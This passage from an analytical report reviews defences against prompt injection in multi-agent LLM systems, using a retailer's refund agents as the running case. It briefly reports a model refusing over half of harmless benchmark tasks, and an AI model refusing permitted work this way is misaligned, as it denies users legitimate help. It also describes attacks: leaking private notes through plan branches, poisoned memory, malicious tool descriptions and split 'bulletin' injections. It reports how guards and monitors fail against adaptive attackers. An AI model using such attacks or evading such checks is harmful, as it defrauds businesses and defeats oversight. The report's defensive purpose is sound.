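Girrens and Wang's SPA system combines a fixed plan with labelled memory for a single agent. It stores each result as a value, its label, and a description of what it represents. When a new request arrives, the planner receives only the descriptions. For example, a description could indicate that the store contains a recall notice for a kettle without exposing the notice's text to the planner. The system retrieves the value, with its original label, only while the plan is running.

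SPA also handles a leak that *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* demonstrates in designs that label data but not decisions. An injected instruction can make the quarantined model answer 1 exactly when a private note contains a 1. If the plan branches on that answer, anyone who can observe which branch ran learns what the note contained. SPA prevents this by applying the label of a condition to every step that depends on it:

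label(step) = label(its inputs) combined with label(the condition)

The same rule would reject the refund code shown earlier, because the payment depends on a condition that came from the customer's email. The retailer would have to let the payment tool accept untrusted input and rely on the payment program's own checks.

SPA reduced attack success to 0.0% on AgentDojo and to 0.2% on a longer version in which later requests reuse earlier results. Its label checks lowered the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the longer one. The checks affected retrieval much less. When an earlier result was available, the agent found it in 89.9% of cases with the checks and 95.4% without them. So most of the drop in completed tasks came from forbidding the agent to act on what it found.

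An optional mode in SPA addresses malicious tool descriptions. A model derives a list of abstract tools from the user's request alone, the planner works from that list, and the software then matches the abstract tools to the installed ones. If a supplier's tool description said to waive approval, that text would never reach the planner. However, the matching often fails, which makes the whole request fail.

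*SafeFlow* (2026) attaches labels that follow data through every message and memory retrieval in a multi-agent system. A rule blocks the final action if the labels on its path match a forbidden combination, and can release it only if the task needs the action and its target is authorised. A model may point to evidence, but its explanations cannot remove a label, so the decision does not depend on anything the attacker can influence. The default labels cover leaked secrets and dangerous commands, so the retailer would have to define its own for refunds.

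Peters-Gill and colleagues tested several agents without a shared store, and Girrens and Wang tested stored results with one agent. Neither study tested five agents writing to the same store.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take a simpler approach and restrict what each agent can do. They argue that a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current models, but an agent built for one application can.

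| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Get the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Distort the answer for that document |
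| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only through named variables | Corrupt the values of the variables |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's text before the model writes its reply | Influence the request derived from that text |

Map-reduce would suit the intake stage. A fresh model with no tools could read each email and return an order number and a reason, so one customer's email could not affect how the system reads another's.

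One of the paper's ten case studies is a customer-service chatbot for a furniture retailer. The case study assumes that the chatbot looks up only material the company wrote, with no product reviews, so the main danger is the customer's own prompt. The safest design compares each request with a list of approved requests by vector similarity and carries out only those that match, but it will turn away honest customers whose requests nobody foresaw. A looser design uses a model to check whether the request is about furniture, but this fails when an attacker puts a furniture question and an unrelated one in the same message.

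The support system violates the case study's main assumption, because its store contains notes from strangers' emails. The retailer would need to separate policy notes from case notes before adopting the design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess the patterns by argument, without a benchmark, so there are no attack rates or completion rates to compare with those of CaMeL and Fides. They recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

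### Intent-to-execution integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, propose a standard for judging such designs. They compare an agent to a compiler, which must preserve the meaning of a program as it translates it into machine instructions. An agent should likewise preserve what the user meant, which requires four properties:

- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
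- Data flow integrity: data reaches only the destinations that its provenance allows, even across sessions.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant material in the data does not change the agent's decisions.
- Tool integrity: every tool does only what its supplier has declared.

They define judgment integrity with an equation. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data that the agent must read, and J(q, d) its decision. If an attacker adds material δ that would not change a correct reasoner's answer, then the decision should stay the same:

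J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

For example, a line calling a scientific paper the best in its field should not raise the score that a reviewing agent gives it.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties together are sufficient, because at each step an agent reasons, constructs an action or executes it, and the properties protect all three. But the argument works only if the user's intentions deserve protection. A customer who lies about a kettle does not corrupt any step, and the agent faithfully does what he wants. It is also unclear whether the lie counts as irrelevant material. The lie does not change what the retailer owes, but a perfect reasoner with only the email might still believe it.

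None of the eleven defences that Qu and colleagues examined has all four properties. They credit CaMeL with full instruction and data flow integrity but neither of the other two properties. Boundary laundering shows that even those two hold only for a single agent. The proposal is a standard for judging defences, with no implementation or benchmark, so its practical drawbacks have not been measured. Qu and colleagues concede that strict separation severely restricts agents whose decisions depend on outside data, and they call full integrity an ideal that current systems cannot reach.

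### What models can judge and rules cannot

One reason to put more of the defence inside the model is that some decisions need judgment. A fixed rule can compare an amount with a price, but it cannot tell whether a complaint is plausible or whether a friendly note is really an instruction. Qu and colleagues explain that isolation does not help here because the untrusted text is the evidence for the decision, so the agent has to read it. Models and filters can also respond to attacks that nobody wrote a rule for. One example is the language model that judged new entries in Gao and colleagues' memory tests.

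In the industry proposal *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) consider CaMeL and similar designs impractical in many deployments because these designs slow the system down and force developers to restructure it. A2AS instead puts tags around untrusted text, adds security instructions to the context window, and relies largely on the model's own reasoning to follow them.

The results for the newest models support this view. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered those two models' task success by about 14 percentage points. A retailer looking only at these figures might reasonably decide against it.

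However, results from a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence of how a model would handle an adaptive attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as general robustness, and cite large-scale tests in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model tested. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that defences based on instructions depend on the model's reasoning, so protection varies between models. A cautious model may also refuse harmless work. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test.

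The placement rule allows a compromise in which models can veto actions but never authorise them. If the payment program requires both its own checks and the reviewer's approval, an attacker who deceives the reviewer still faces the limits on amount, card and order. The reviewer can also stop a suspicious refund that passes all the fixed checks. An attacker could try to make the reviewer reject honest claims, so rejected cases should go to a clerk. The number of these cases should be kept low, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

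This compromise reduces usefulness far less than a full flow-control system does, because the payment checks do not restrict how agents plan or what they read. It suits refunds because a small program can check most of what matters about a payment. A research assistant that writes free-form reports has no equivalent of the sales records, so the greater loss of usefulness under CaMeL or Fides would be easier to justify.

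### Dividing the work within one deployment

The retailer probably rents its models and uses someone else's agent framework, so it cannot build every control itself.

Only the model developer can train a model to resist injected instructions, but the developer cannot know which customers the retailer owes money. Neelou and colleagues point out that engineers who use another company's model cannot use defences that require retraining it. The retailer can still choose among models, but to do so it needs developers to publish attack rates, preferably from tests with adaptive attackers.

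The framework's author writes the code that every tool call, message and memory access passes through, so they are best placed to provide complete mediation. That means a point where the deployer's checks run before each action, separate channels for instructions and data between agents, and labels that stay with memory entries. SPA is a good model for handling failed checks. If any check fails, it stops the request, so the planner cannot keep revising its plan until something passes. Frameworks often leave such checks to individual features, as the OpenClaw advisories showed.

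The deployer has to supply the policies, because they depend on the business. SPA treats the deployer's labels, rules for each tool and links between tool names and programs as trustworthy, so a mistake there undermines everything else. Qu and colleagues warn that writing rules by hand for each tool becomes impractical with many third-party tools. The retailer has only a few, so it can write a strict rule for each.

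Tool suppliers are harder to rely on. Qu and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 add-on skills for agents. A2AS includes behaviour certificates, which list the tools, files and other resources an agent may use. Software outside the model enforces these limits. Either the agent's developer or the organisation deploying it can issue a certificate. The retailer should issue its own after inspecting the software, since a malicious supplier could certify whatever access it needs for an attack.

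These duties are easy to leave unassigned, as the suppliers' replies to the ServiceNow and Claude Code attacks showed. The retailer should write down who provides each control in its table, and take responsibility for any control that no supplier has promised in writing.

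## How much protection do several layers of defence add?

A refund in the support system now has to pass both the reviewer agent and the payment program. How much protection the two checks provide together depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. Chu recommends "multiple independent controls at different layers", from a safety-trained model to mandatory human review of irreversible actions, and much of the expected benefit depends on the controls being independent.

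### When miss rates multiply

Suppose three defences each miss 10% of attacks. If they are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not make the others more likely to miss, then 0.1³ = 0.1% of attacks get past all three.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three for a common reason, while each defence still misses 10% overall. Each then misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks, and the share that gets past all three is

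0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, fifty times the first figure. A team that tested each defence separately would measure 10% in both cases and could not tell them apart. A fourth defence with the same weakness would still leave the total at 5%. Multiplying the three rates here repeats the mistake of counting a shared node in an attack tree more than once.

The theory comes from reliability engineering. Engineers had hoped that separate teams would write versions of a program that failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, report that experiments found strongly correlated failures, although several versions together were still much more reliable on average than one. They apply the same mathematics to two intrusion detectors, A and B. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that A misses a particular attack x, and Q_A the average of that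 probability over all the attacks that might arrive. Then

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance term is positive when the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones that B tends to miss. This can happen without any shared flaw, because some attacks are harder to detect. If each detector misses 2% of crude attacks and 18% of subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common, each misses 10% overall. Both miss (0.02² + 0.18²)/2 = 1.64% of attacks, more than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. But if A misses 18% of subtle attacks and 2% of crude ones, and B does the reverse, both miss only 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36%.

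Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to pursue such differences. Designers can separate the defences, for example by running them on different machines. They can force the defences to use different methods. Or they can choose each defence for its strength against the attacks the others are most likely to miss, which requires measuring miss rates by type of attack. The payment program and the reviewer are close to the third approach, since the program checks amounts and the reviewer judges stories.

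### Common causes in agent systems

If an agent and its guard use the same base model, the same attack can defeat both. For example, wording that works on an orchestrator will probably also work on a reviewer that runs on the same model.

A poisoned context can mislead agents even when they run on different models. For example, the reviewer and the refund agent might both retrieve the same false refund rule. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar limit for models that write and check software. However many models check a program, they judge it against a specification that they did not write and cannot question. In an older example from Littlewood and Strigini, an attacker breaks into one of several redundant servers and corrupts something they all depend on, so each extra server gives the attacker another place to break in.

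The attacker can also be the common cause of the defences' failures. A miss rate is an average over a mixture of attacks, and the attacker chooses the mixture. In the example with three defences, 5% of attacks defeat them all. Someone who finds one of those attacks can use it every time, so the share of attacks that get past the retailer's defences could be far higher than 5%.

### How often models make the same mistakes

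Using different models for different agents should help only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

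Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A retailer that replaces two mediocre models with two of the best may therefore get fewer errors from each model but more overlap between the errors that remain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote cannot identify which one.

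These figures do not translate directly into miss rates for guards. A guard usually answers yes or no, so two guards that are both wrong about a case automatically agree. Their combined protection depends on how often they are wrong about the same case. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of three agents that sorted cases, in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would be if the agents erred independently. The agents agreed in 57.2% of the errors, so a rule that called in a person only when the agents disagreed would have missed more than half of the errors.

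Mixing models has some value. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study of generated software in which combining models made their failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the failures were independent. The paper treats different vendor names as weak evidence that models fail independently, because vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models.

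### Rules and judges in front of an agent's actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) reports a more direct test. It evaluated checks that inspect an agent's proposed action before it runs. These were a rule layer of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges. Each judge could allow the action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person. The test set contained 1,119 actions, 560 of which should be blocked.

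| Pair of checks | Miss rate of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

These rates count a referral to a person as a catch. To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent layers each pair is worth:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

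Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Two independent layers give n = 2. Pairs of judges gave n = 1.2 to 1.6, and the rule layer paired with a judge gave n = 1.8 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. When Yang added a DeepSeek judge and recorded exactly which version answered, pairing it with the other judges gave n = 1.3 to 1.4.

A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much protection it added to other checks. Yang extended the rules to cover more attacks on cloud services, which reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But the new rules caught no attacks that any group of three judges had missed.

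For the retailer, these results favour keeping the payment program and the reviewer over adding a second reviewer agent. They need some caution. Yang also wrote the software that contains the rule layer, and the test actions came from the same project. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in one part of the test set, which covered cloud and network tasks they were not designed for, so a layer can fail independently and still be weak. On 558 actions from another team's collection, every check missed most cases, and the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang concludes that the tests detected no correlation between rules and judges but did not establish independence. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knows the rules' text patterns can try to write an action that matches none of them.

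### Four defences on six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a 2026 workshop paper, Paul and Nandy tested a stack of defences on a whole multi-agent system, in which six agents analysed financial documents. They tried 14 attack routes with 50 malicious texts each, 700 in all. They ran the tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are now old models, and reported the highest success rate for each route.

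The defences were signed messages with a record of their origin, checks on text entering or leaving each agent, tool permissions limited to each agent's role, and a monitor for unusual communication. The table shows attack success rates. The last column averages the published category rates, weighted by the number of routes in each category.

| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool output (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Manipulated orchestrator (3) | All 14 routes |
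|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages added | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Text checks added | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Limited permissions added | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Monitor added | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four added | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The paper reports an overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but its category rates average 3.2%. Some rates are also impossible with 50 attempts per route, since 2.8% of 200 attempts would be 5.6 successes. The exact values are therefore doubtful, though the reduction is large on either figure.

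No single defence brought the average below 18%, because each was strong only against certain routes. Littlewood and Strigini recommend combining defences that complement each other in this way. The table also allows a rough test of whether the defences act independently. If each defence let through the same fraction of attacks in the stack as it did alone, 6.2%, 6.6%, 2.2% and 1.3% of attacks would succeed in the four categories. The observed rates are lower in the first three categories and higher in the last, where several defences probably stopped the same attacks.

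The result for signed messages is surprising, because a deceived agent's software still produces a valid signature. Perhaps the attack texts arrived without signatures, or the record of origin provided most of the protection.

While preparing the attack texts, the researchers revised those that failed against the system prompts. They then kept the texts fixed, so nobody revised an attack after seeing the four defences. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defences may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

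### When the attacker adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to make a model break its developer's rules). They designed their attacks with the defences in mind and used a large amount of computing power. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

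Two defences that change the wording of the prompt let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. For a model trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and a fourth failed 71% of the time. One defence relied partly on a test hidden from the attacker. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the test and 95% when they did, so secrecy gave some protection.

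The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants beat the defences on every task in a selected group, while an automated attack succeeded on 69% of those tasks.

These results show that a low success rate for fixed attacks can be weak evidence of protection, which undermines any claim based on the 3.2% or 4.2% in the six-agent test. They are weaker evidence about stacked defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested the defences one at a time. They report that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors, but give no success rate for these. All 12 defences relied on how a model reads or classifies text, and none was a fixed limit outside the model, such as the payment program's rule that money goes back only to the original card.

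### Delay, false alarms and tired reviewers

The delay in the six-agent test was small. Signing took 3 milliseconds per message and the text check took 12, which added 225 milliseconds (4.7%) to a 15-message task. Using a language model as an additional guard would usually add more delay, because the system has to wait for another model's answer.

False alarms are more of a problem because any single check can raise one. Paul and Nandy give a false-alarm rate of 2.3% for their text check. If that rate applies to each message and the alarms are independent, about 30% of honest 15-message tasks would set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵). Correlation between alarms helps here, because alarms concentrated in fewer tasks disturb fewer customers.

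The false-alarm rate can also change unexpectedly. In one of Yang's test runs, a judge objected to 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 6 in an earlier run recorded as using the same version of the model. The instructions and the way the software delivered the cases differed between the runs, so a retailer should measure false alarms again after changing either.

Many systems send doubtful cases to a person, which adds another layer that can fail. Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day, of which 5 are fraudulent, and three independent guards each flag 2.3% of honest requests. A clerk who reviews every flagged request would see about 67 honest ones a day and at most 5 fraudulent ones. After weeks of approving almost everything, the clerk may stop reading closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. An attacker can make it worse by sending many harmless requests that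 look suspicious.

Yang's data show how much can depend on the person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer. If the reviewer stops a share h of these, the judge and reviewer together miss

1.4% + 8.4% × (1 − h)

The miss rate is 1.4% with a perfectly attentive reviewer and 9.8% with one who approves everything. Yang's study had no human reviewers, so it does not show where between those limits a real one would fall. It cites a 2026 paper by Turan that models reviewer fatigue but does not measure it. The retailer could measure h by occasionally adding known fraudulent requests to the clerk's queue, and could keep the queue short by sending the clerk only large or unusual refunds.

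### The case for imperfect layers

Defenders of layered security can reply that a layer does not have to be independent or perfect to be useful. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes the point mathematically. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ whose misses have correlation ρ,

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Yang reports an earlier study of jailbreak defences in which the correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 against an adaptive attacker. At those values, the two layers together would miss 3.7% to 7.8% of attacks, which is far worse than the 1% expected if their misses were independent but better than the 10% that one layer misses. Yang's two judges together also missed about half as many harmful actions as either did alone.

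*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) argues that layering favours the defender, because the attacker has to cross every layer while the defender needs to hold only the ones that the attack must pass. In one configuration of OpenClaw, every attack got past the language model, but none got through the whole system. After a refusal, the model tried to reach the same goal by another route, so an outer layer has to cover every route.

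The mathematical argument assumes that both layers examine the same input. In a real system, one layer often changes the input to the next, so adding a layer can reduce protection. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), which simulates agents operating safety-critical control rooms, a full set of guardrails reduced attack success by 11 to 17 percentage points with GPT-5.4-mini but increased it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. The suggested explanation is that the guardrails recognised only structured output, such as formal action requests, while Haiku expressed more of its harmful decisions in ordinary prose. That would explain why the guardrails didn't help, but not why more attacks succeeded.

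There is less evidence that layers increase the effort an attack takes. Littlewood and Strigini reason that guessing a separate password for each of N servers takes about N times the effort, but that a flaw common to all the servers removes most of the extra work. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break, so their high success rates are compatible with a large increase in effort. They say that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers, and still recommend them as a limited part of a broader defence. This matters for a retailer because someone seeking a €40 refund is unlikely to rent a cluster of computers for a day.

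The chance of detection matters most when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after a failed attempt the retailer identifies and blocks the attacker with probability d. If the attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p) and failed attempts are never detected, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each failure carries a 20% chance that the defender shuts the attacker out (d), the attacker's overall chance of success falls to about 21%. Reducing p to 1% as well lowers it to about 5%. The monitor in the six-agent experiment caught 84% of attempts to manipulate the orchestrator, but neither that experiment nor the one by Nasr and colleagues measured d.

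Blocking an email address would achieve little, because a new one is free. The rule about the original card is more useful here too, because the attacker can't get money without a real order and a card that can receive the refund. The retailer can therefore block the card and the delivery address along with the email account, and the attacker then has to make another purchase under another identity to try again.

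## Where does assigning threats to layers break down?

A single refund fraud can pass through an email, a message, a note in the memory store and a payment. A team that assigns threats to layers has to choose which one of these to defend. That choice matters because, according to Chu's mathematical non-transferability proposition, a control that reads only one layer's data does not help against an attack placed only in another layer's data.

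### The argument for assignment

The proposition has three conditions:

- The data of the two layers do not overlap.
- The control's decision depends only on its own layer's data. Chu calls such a control pure.
- The attack changes only the other layer's data, so the control receives the same mix of inputs as before.

Under these conditions,

P(control raises an alert | attack) = P(control raises an alert | no attack)

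A pure control always gives the same answer to the same input, so if its inputs look the same with and without the attack, its alerts do too. Suppose a mail filter flags 2% of emails, and an insider types a false refund rule directly into the memory store. The emails have not changed, so the filter still flags 2% of them, none of those alerts is related to the insider, and a better mail filter would not detect the attack either.

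Chu concludes that an attacker will target whichever layer has no control, so every layer needs its own control. He considers the purity condition realistic because most deployed controls read one kind of data.

The condition on the attack is much more demanding. In the main text, Chu wrongly infers that the control's input stays the same because the layers' data do not overlap. A false note can cause extra payment requests, even though notes and payment requests are different data. His appendix repairs the proof by defining the attack as one that leaves the control's input unchanged. This makes the proposition true almost by definition, and it excludes any attack that changes the data the control reads.

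### One sentence in several layers

Few attacks on the support system meet that definition. Take the false claim that broken kettles qualify for a full refund without review.

| Form the sentence takes | Layer in Chu's model | Control that could read it there |
|---|---|---|
| A line in a customer's email | L4, tool execution | A filter on incoming mail |
| Part of the intake agent's summary | L5, coordination | A check on messages |
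| A note in the store | L3, memory | A check before writing |
| The reason the refund agent gives when it calls the payment tool | L4, tool execution | The payment program |

The claim stays the same even if its wording changes along the way, so a program that recognises it in an email could also recognise it in a note. Installing that program in four places would not show that each layer needs a different kind of control, although Chu could count each installation as a separate control.

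A control in one layer can also stop an attack that began in another. If the false rule leads the orchestrator to skip the reviewer, the payment program will not pay, because it requires a record of the reviewer's approval. The program can block this attack on memory without ever reading the store because an attack meant to extract money must eventually produce a payment request.

Chu describes the data in the foundation layer (L1) as trained weights in one passage and as tokens in another. If the layer includes tokens, it overlaps with every other layer that handles text, because a model reads emails, notes and messages as tokens. If it includes only weights, then a filter that reads tokens is not a foundation-layer control, although Chu gives one as an example of such a control.

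Chu acknowledges much of this. His appendix excludes attacks that span layers, though he writes elsewhere that dangerous attacks often do. He also says that memory and tool execution are not independent attack surfaces, since in his refund case a remark in a tool's output poisons the memory. The proposition therefore excludes many of the attacks he considers dangerous.

To defend against attacks that spread between agents, he recommends signed messages, models from different families, monitoring for correlated behaviour, and isolated communication channels. He lists "compromise via shared L3 memory" among the remaining risks. A retailer that classified the threat as a coordination problem and installed all four controls would still have left its shared memory store open to attacks, including those between the twelve pairs of agents that can reach each other only through it.

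The proposition remains useful as a check on coverage. A team can list the data each control reads or restricts, then check whether a given attack passes through that data. If it doesn't, the team should not count the control as a defence against that attack. In Paul and Nandy's test of six agents, for example, signing messages did nothing against attacks through user input or tool output, but it made attacks on the orchestrator less successful, presumably because some of those attacks also used messages.

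### How a summary hides its source

A team may put a control at every layer and still lose track of where a claim came from. Consider what the records would show as the false refund rule moves through the original support system:

1. The mail software records that a stranger wrote the email.
2. The message log records that the intake agent wrote the summary.
3. The store records that the orchestrator wrote the note.
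4. The case file records that the reviewer approved a refund "in line with policy".

Every record is accurate, but the claim appears to come from a more trustworthy source each time. Idan Habler of Cisco, who named the MemoryTrap attack, calls this "trust laundering". Each layer's control worked as designed, because the messages came from the agents named on them, an authorised agent wrote the note, and the payment had the required approval.

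The survey *When Safe Agents Fail Together* traces the same pattern through a set of attacks that hijack an orchestrator's plan. The attacks come from a later study by some of the researchers who tested false error reports. Outside content enters the system, and trusted agents relay it to an agent that can run code or send email. Each step looks valid by itself, and someone can see the violation only by following both the request's origin and the authority behind it along the whole route.

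In *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to the language model itself. Conventional software can label a piece of data and track it, but a language model mixes all its inputs together at every layer of the network. They argue that this makes it nearly impossible to find which input caused a particular decision.

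That is a fair description of what happens inside the model, but software outside it can avoid the problem by attaching the labels of everything the model read to whatever it writes, as Fides and CaMeL do. A customer's claim then keeps its label however many times the model rewords it.

Tracking sources through repeated summaries is imprecise. If each summary draws on five texts, a note may have 5³ = 125 sources after three rounds of rewriting, of which perhaps one mattered. A complete list of sources keeps the retailer from missing the stranger's email, but it does little to help a clerk decide whether the note is sound. A single integrity label stays short but is prone to label creep, where more and more notes end up marked as untrusted.

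Ko and colleagues suggest instead that agents watermark their text by slightly favouring certain words, so that a separate program could later detect which agent wrote which part. They acknowledge that the watermark would have to survive rephrasing by other agents and deliberate attempts to remove it. Like a signature, even a perfect watermark would identify who wrote a claim but not where the claim came from.

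### When every action is allowed

Suppose the retailer asks customers to return a broken item only if it cost more than €50. A group of fraudsters buys forty kettles at €40 each under different names, cards and addresses, and reports that all of them arrived cracked. Each refund matches a real order, goes back to the original card and has the reviewer's approval. The group recovers €1,600 and keeps forty working kettles.

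One of the retailer's own controls helps the group. To defend against memory poisoning, the retailer limits case-note searches to the current customer's notes, so the reviewer never sees any two of the forty stories together. A team that evaluated the memory controls only against memory attacks would probably not notice this side effect.

Chu calls this kind of harm "semantic privilege escalation". An agent makes a series of tool calls, each within its permissions, but their combined effect goes beyond what those permissions were meant to allow. The attacker needs no software flaw, and an access-control system that checks each call separately allows them all.

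However, the kettle fraud does not depend on having several agents, because a single agent handling one case at a time would make the same forty payments. Yang, Xu and colleagues recommend testing whether an attack depends on interaction between agents by comparing the system with a single agent, or by removing the connection between agents and keeping everything else the same. If the attack works equally well without the interaction, the interaction did not cause it.

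A different fraud would need the agents to interact. An attacker emails the retailer, asking it to handle a claim under the kettle maker's "bulletin 7", and publishes a web page stating that products covered by bulletin 7 qualify for a refund without inspection. The intake agent treats the mention of the bulletin as an ordinary reference, and the research agent treats the page as ordinary product information. The two justify skipping the inspection only when the orchestrator combines them. A filter on either agent's input would receive only half of the attack.

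*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks*, a 2026 study described in the survey, isolated the effect of combining fragments of an attack by testing them separately and then together. Another study in the survey led a group of agents to a false conclusion using only true reports, so checking the truth of each message would not have flagged any of them.

Such comparisons are uncommon. Yang, Xu and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, the attack had a counterpart that would work on a single agent, but only six of those compared the two. In 36, the attack had no meaningful single-agent version, and 12 of those varied the relation between agents to measure its effect. Some works belong to both groups. Much of the literature therefore shows that attacks succeed in multi-agent systems without showing that the interaction between agents is responsible.

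Permitted disclosures can also combine to reveal private information. In an example from Ko and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks its personnel agent who earns the most there. Neither answer reveals an individual's salary, but together they do. They present this as a problem between organisations. In their example, though, one company runs both agents, so it could record both questions in one place and compare them, which it couldn't do if it outsourced payroll.

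The parts of an attack may also come from different people at different times. In Matsuoka's scenario of a dormant rule and a later trigger, whoever sends the trigger may not be the person who planted the rule. Deleting the triggering email leaves the rule in memory, and replacing the model leaves a malicious plug-in in place. A team that treats the email as the whole threat may consider the incident closed while the rest of the attack remains.

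Matsuoka warns against treating evidence for each step as evidence for the whole attack, and this warning also applies to the survey by Yang, Xu and colleagues. They acknowledge that they combined findings from several papers to describe an attack that spreads, sways a group decision, gains authority and finally exposes private data.

Someone who favours assigning threats to layers could reply that the kettle fraud only reveals a missing rule in the payment program. This is largely right about financial losses. If the retailer capped total refunds without a return at €500 a week, the group could not take more than that in any week, however many identities it used. Claims above the cap could go to a clerk. This would delay some honest customers, and a malicious group could reach the cap on purpose to delay them.

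Information is harder to limit in this way because it has no running total. After 100 answers, a program checking for combinations that reveal a secret would have to consider 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Ko and colleagues propose a "semantic firewall", a language model that reads the whole conversation and looks for answers that break a policy when combined. They have not tested it. An attacker could try to influence the firewall's model through the text it reads, or ask the two questions from separate accounts.

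### Agents that belong to different organisations

The retailer can impose a spending limit because it owns the payment program. Suppose it stops searching the web for recall notices and asks the kettle maker's agent instead. A stranger fills in the maker's complaint form with a convincing account of a recall. The maker's agent saves this as a safety note and later tells the retailer's research agent that the kettle is under recall, so the retailer refunds the stranger.

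| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle maker | The complaint, the note and its agent's answer | The false answer, but it does not know that money depends on it |
| Retailer | An authenticated answer from the maker's agent, and the refund request | The refund, but it cannot see the complaint behind the answer |
| Payment service | A valid request from the retailer | The transfer, but it has no reason to refuse |

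No one in the table meets all the conditions for holding the control. The maker has the evidence and the retailer can stop the payment, but neither can access the other's systems. A layer model does not help here because each company has its own memory and coordination layers and may have secured both.

Ko and colleagues describe this as a loss of provenance between domains. Each organisation has its own logs, retention rules and auditing tools, so no single audit trail contains the whole chain of events. Privacy law and commercial secrecy usually prevent the organisations from pooling their logs. They may also lack a shared authority that can confirm which organisation each agent belongs to.

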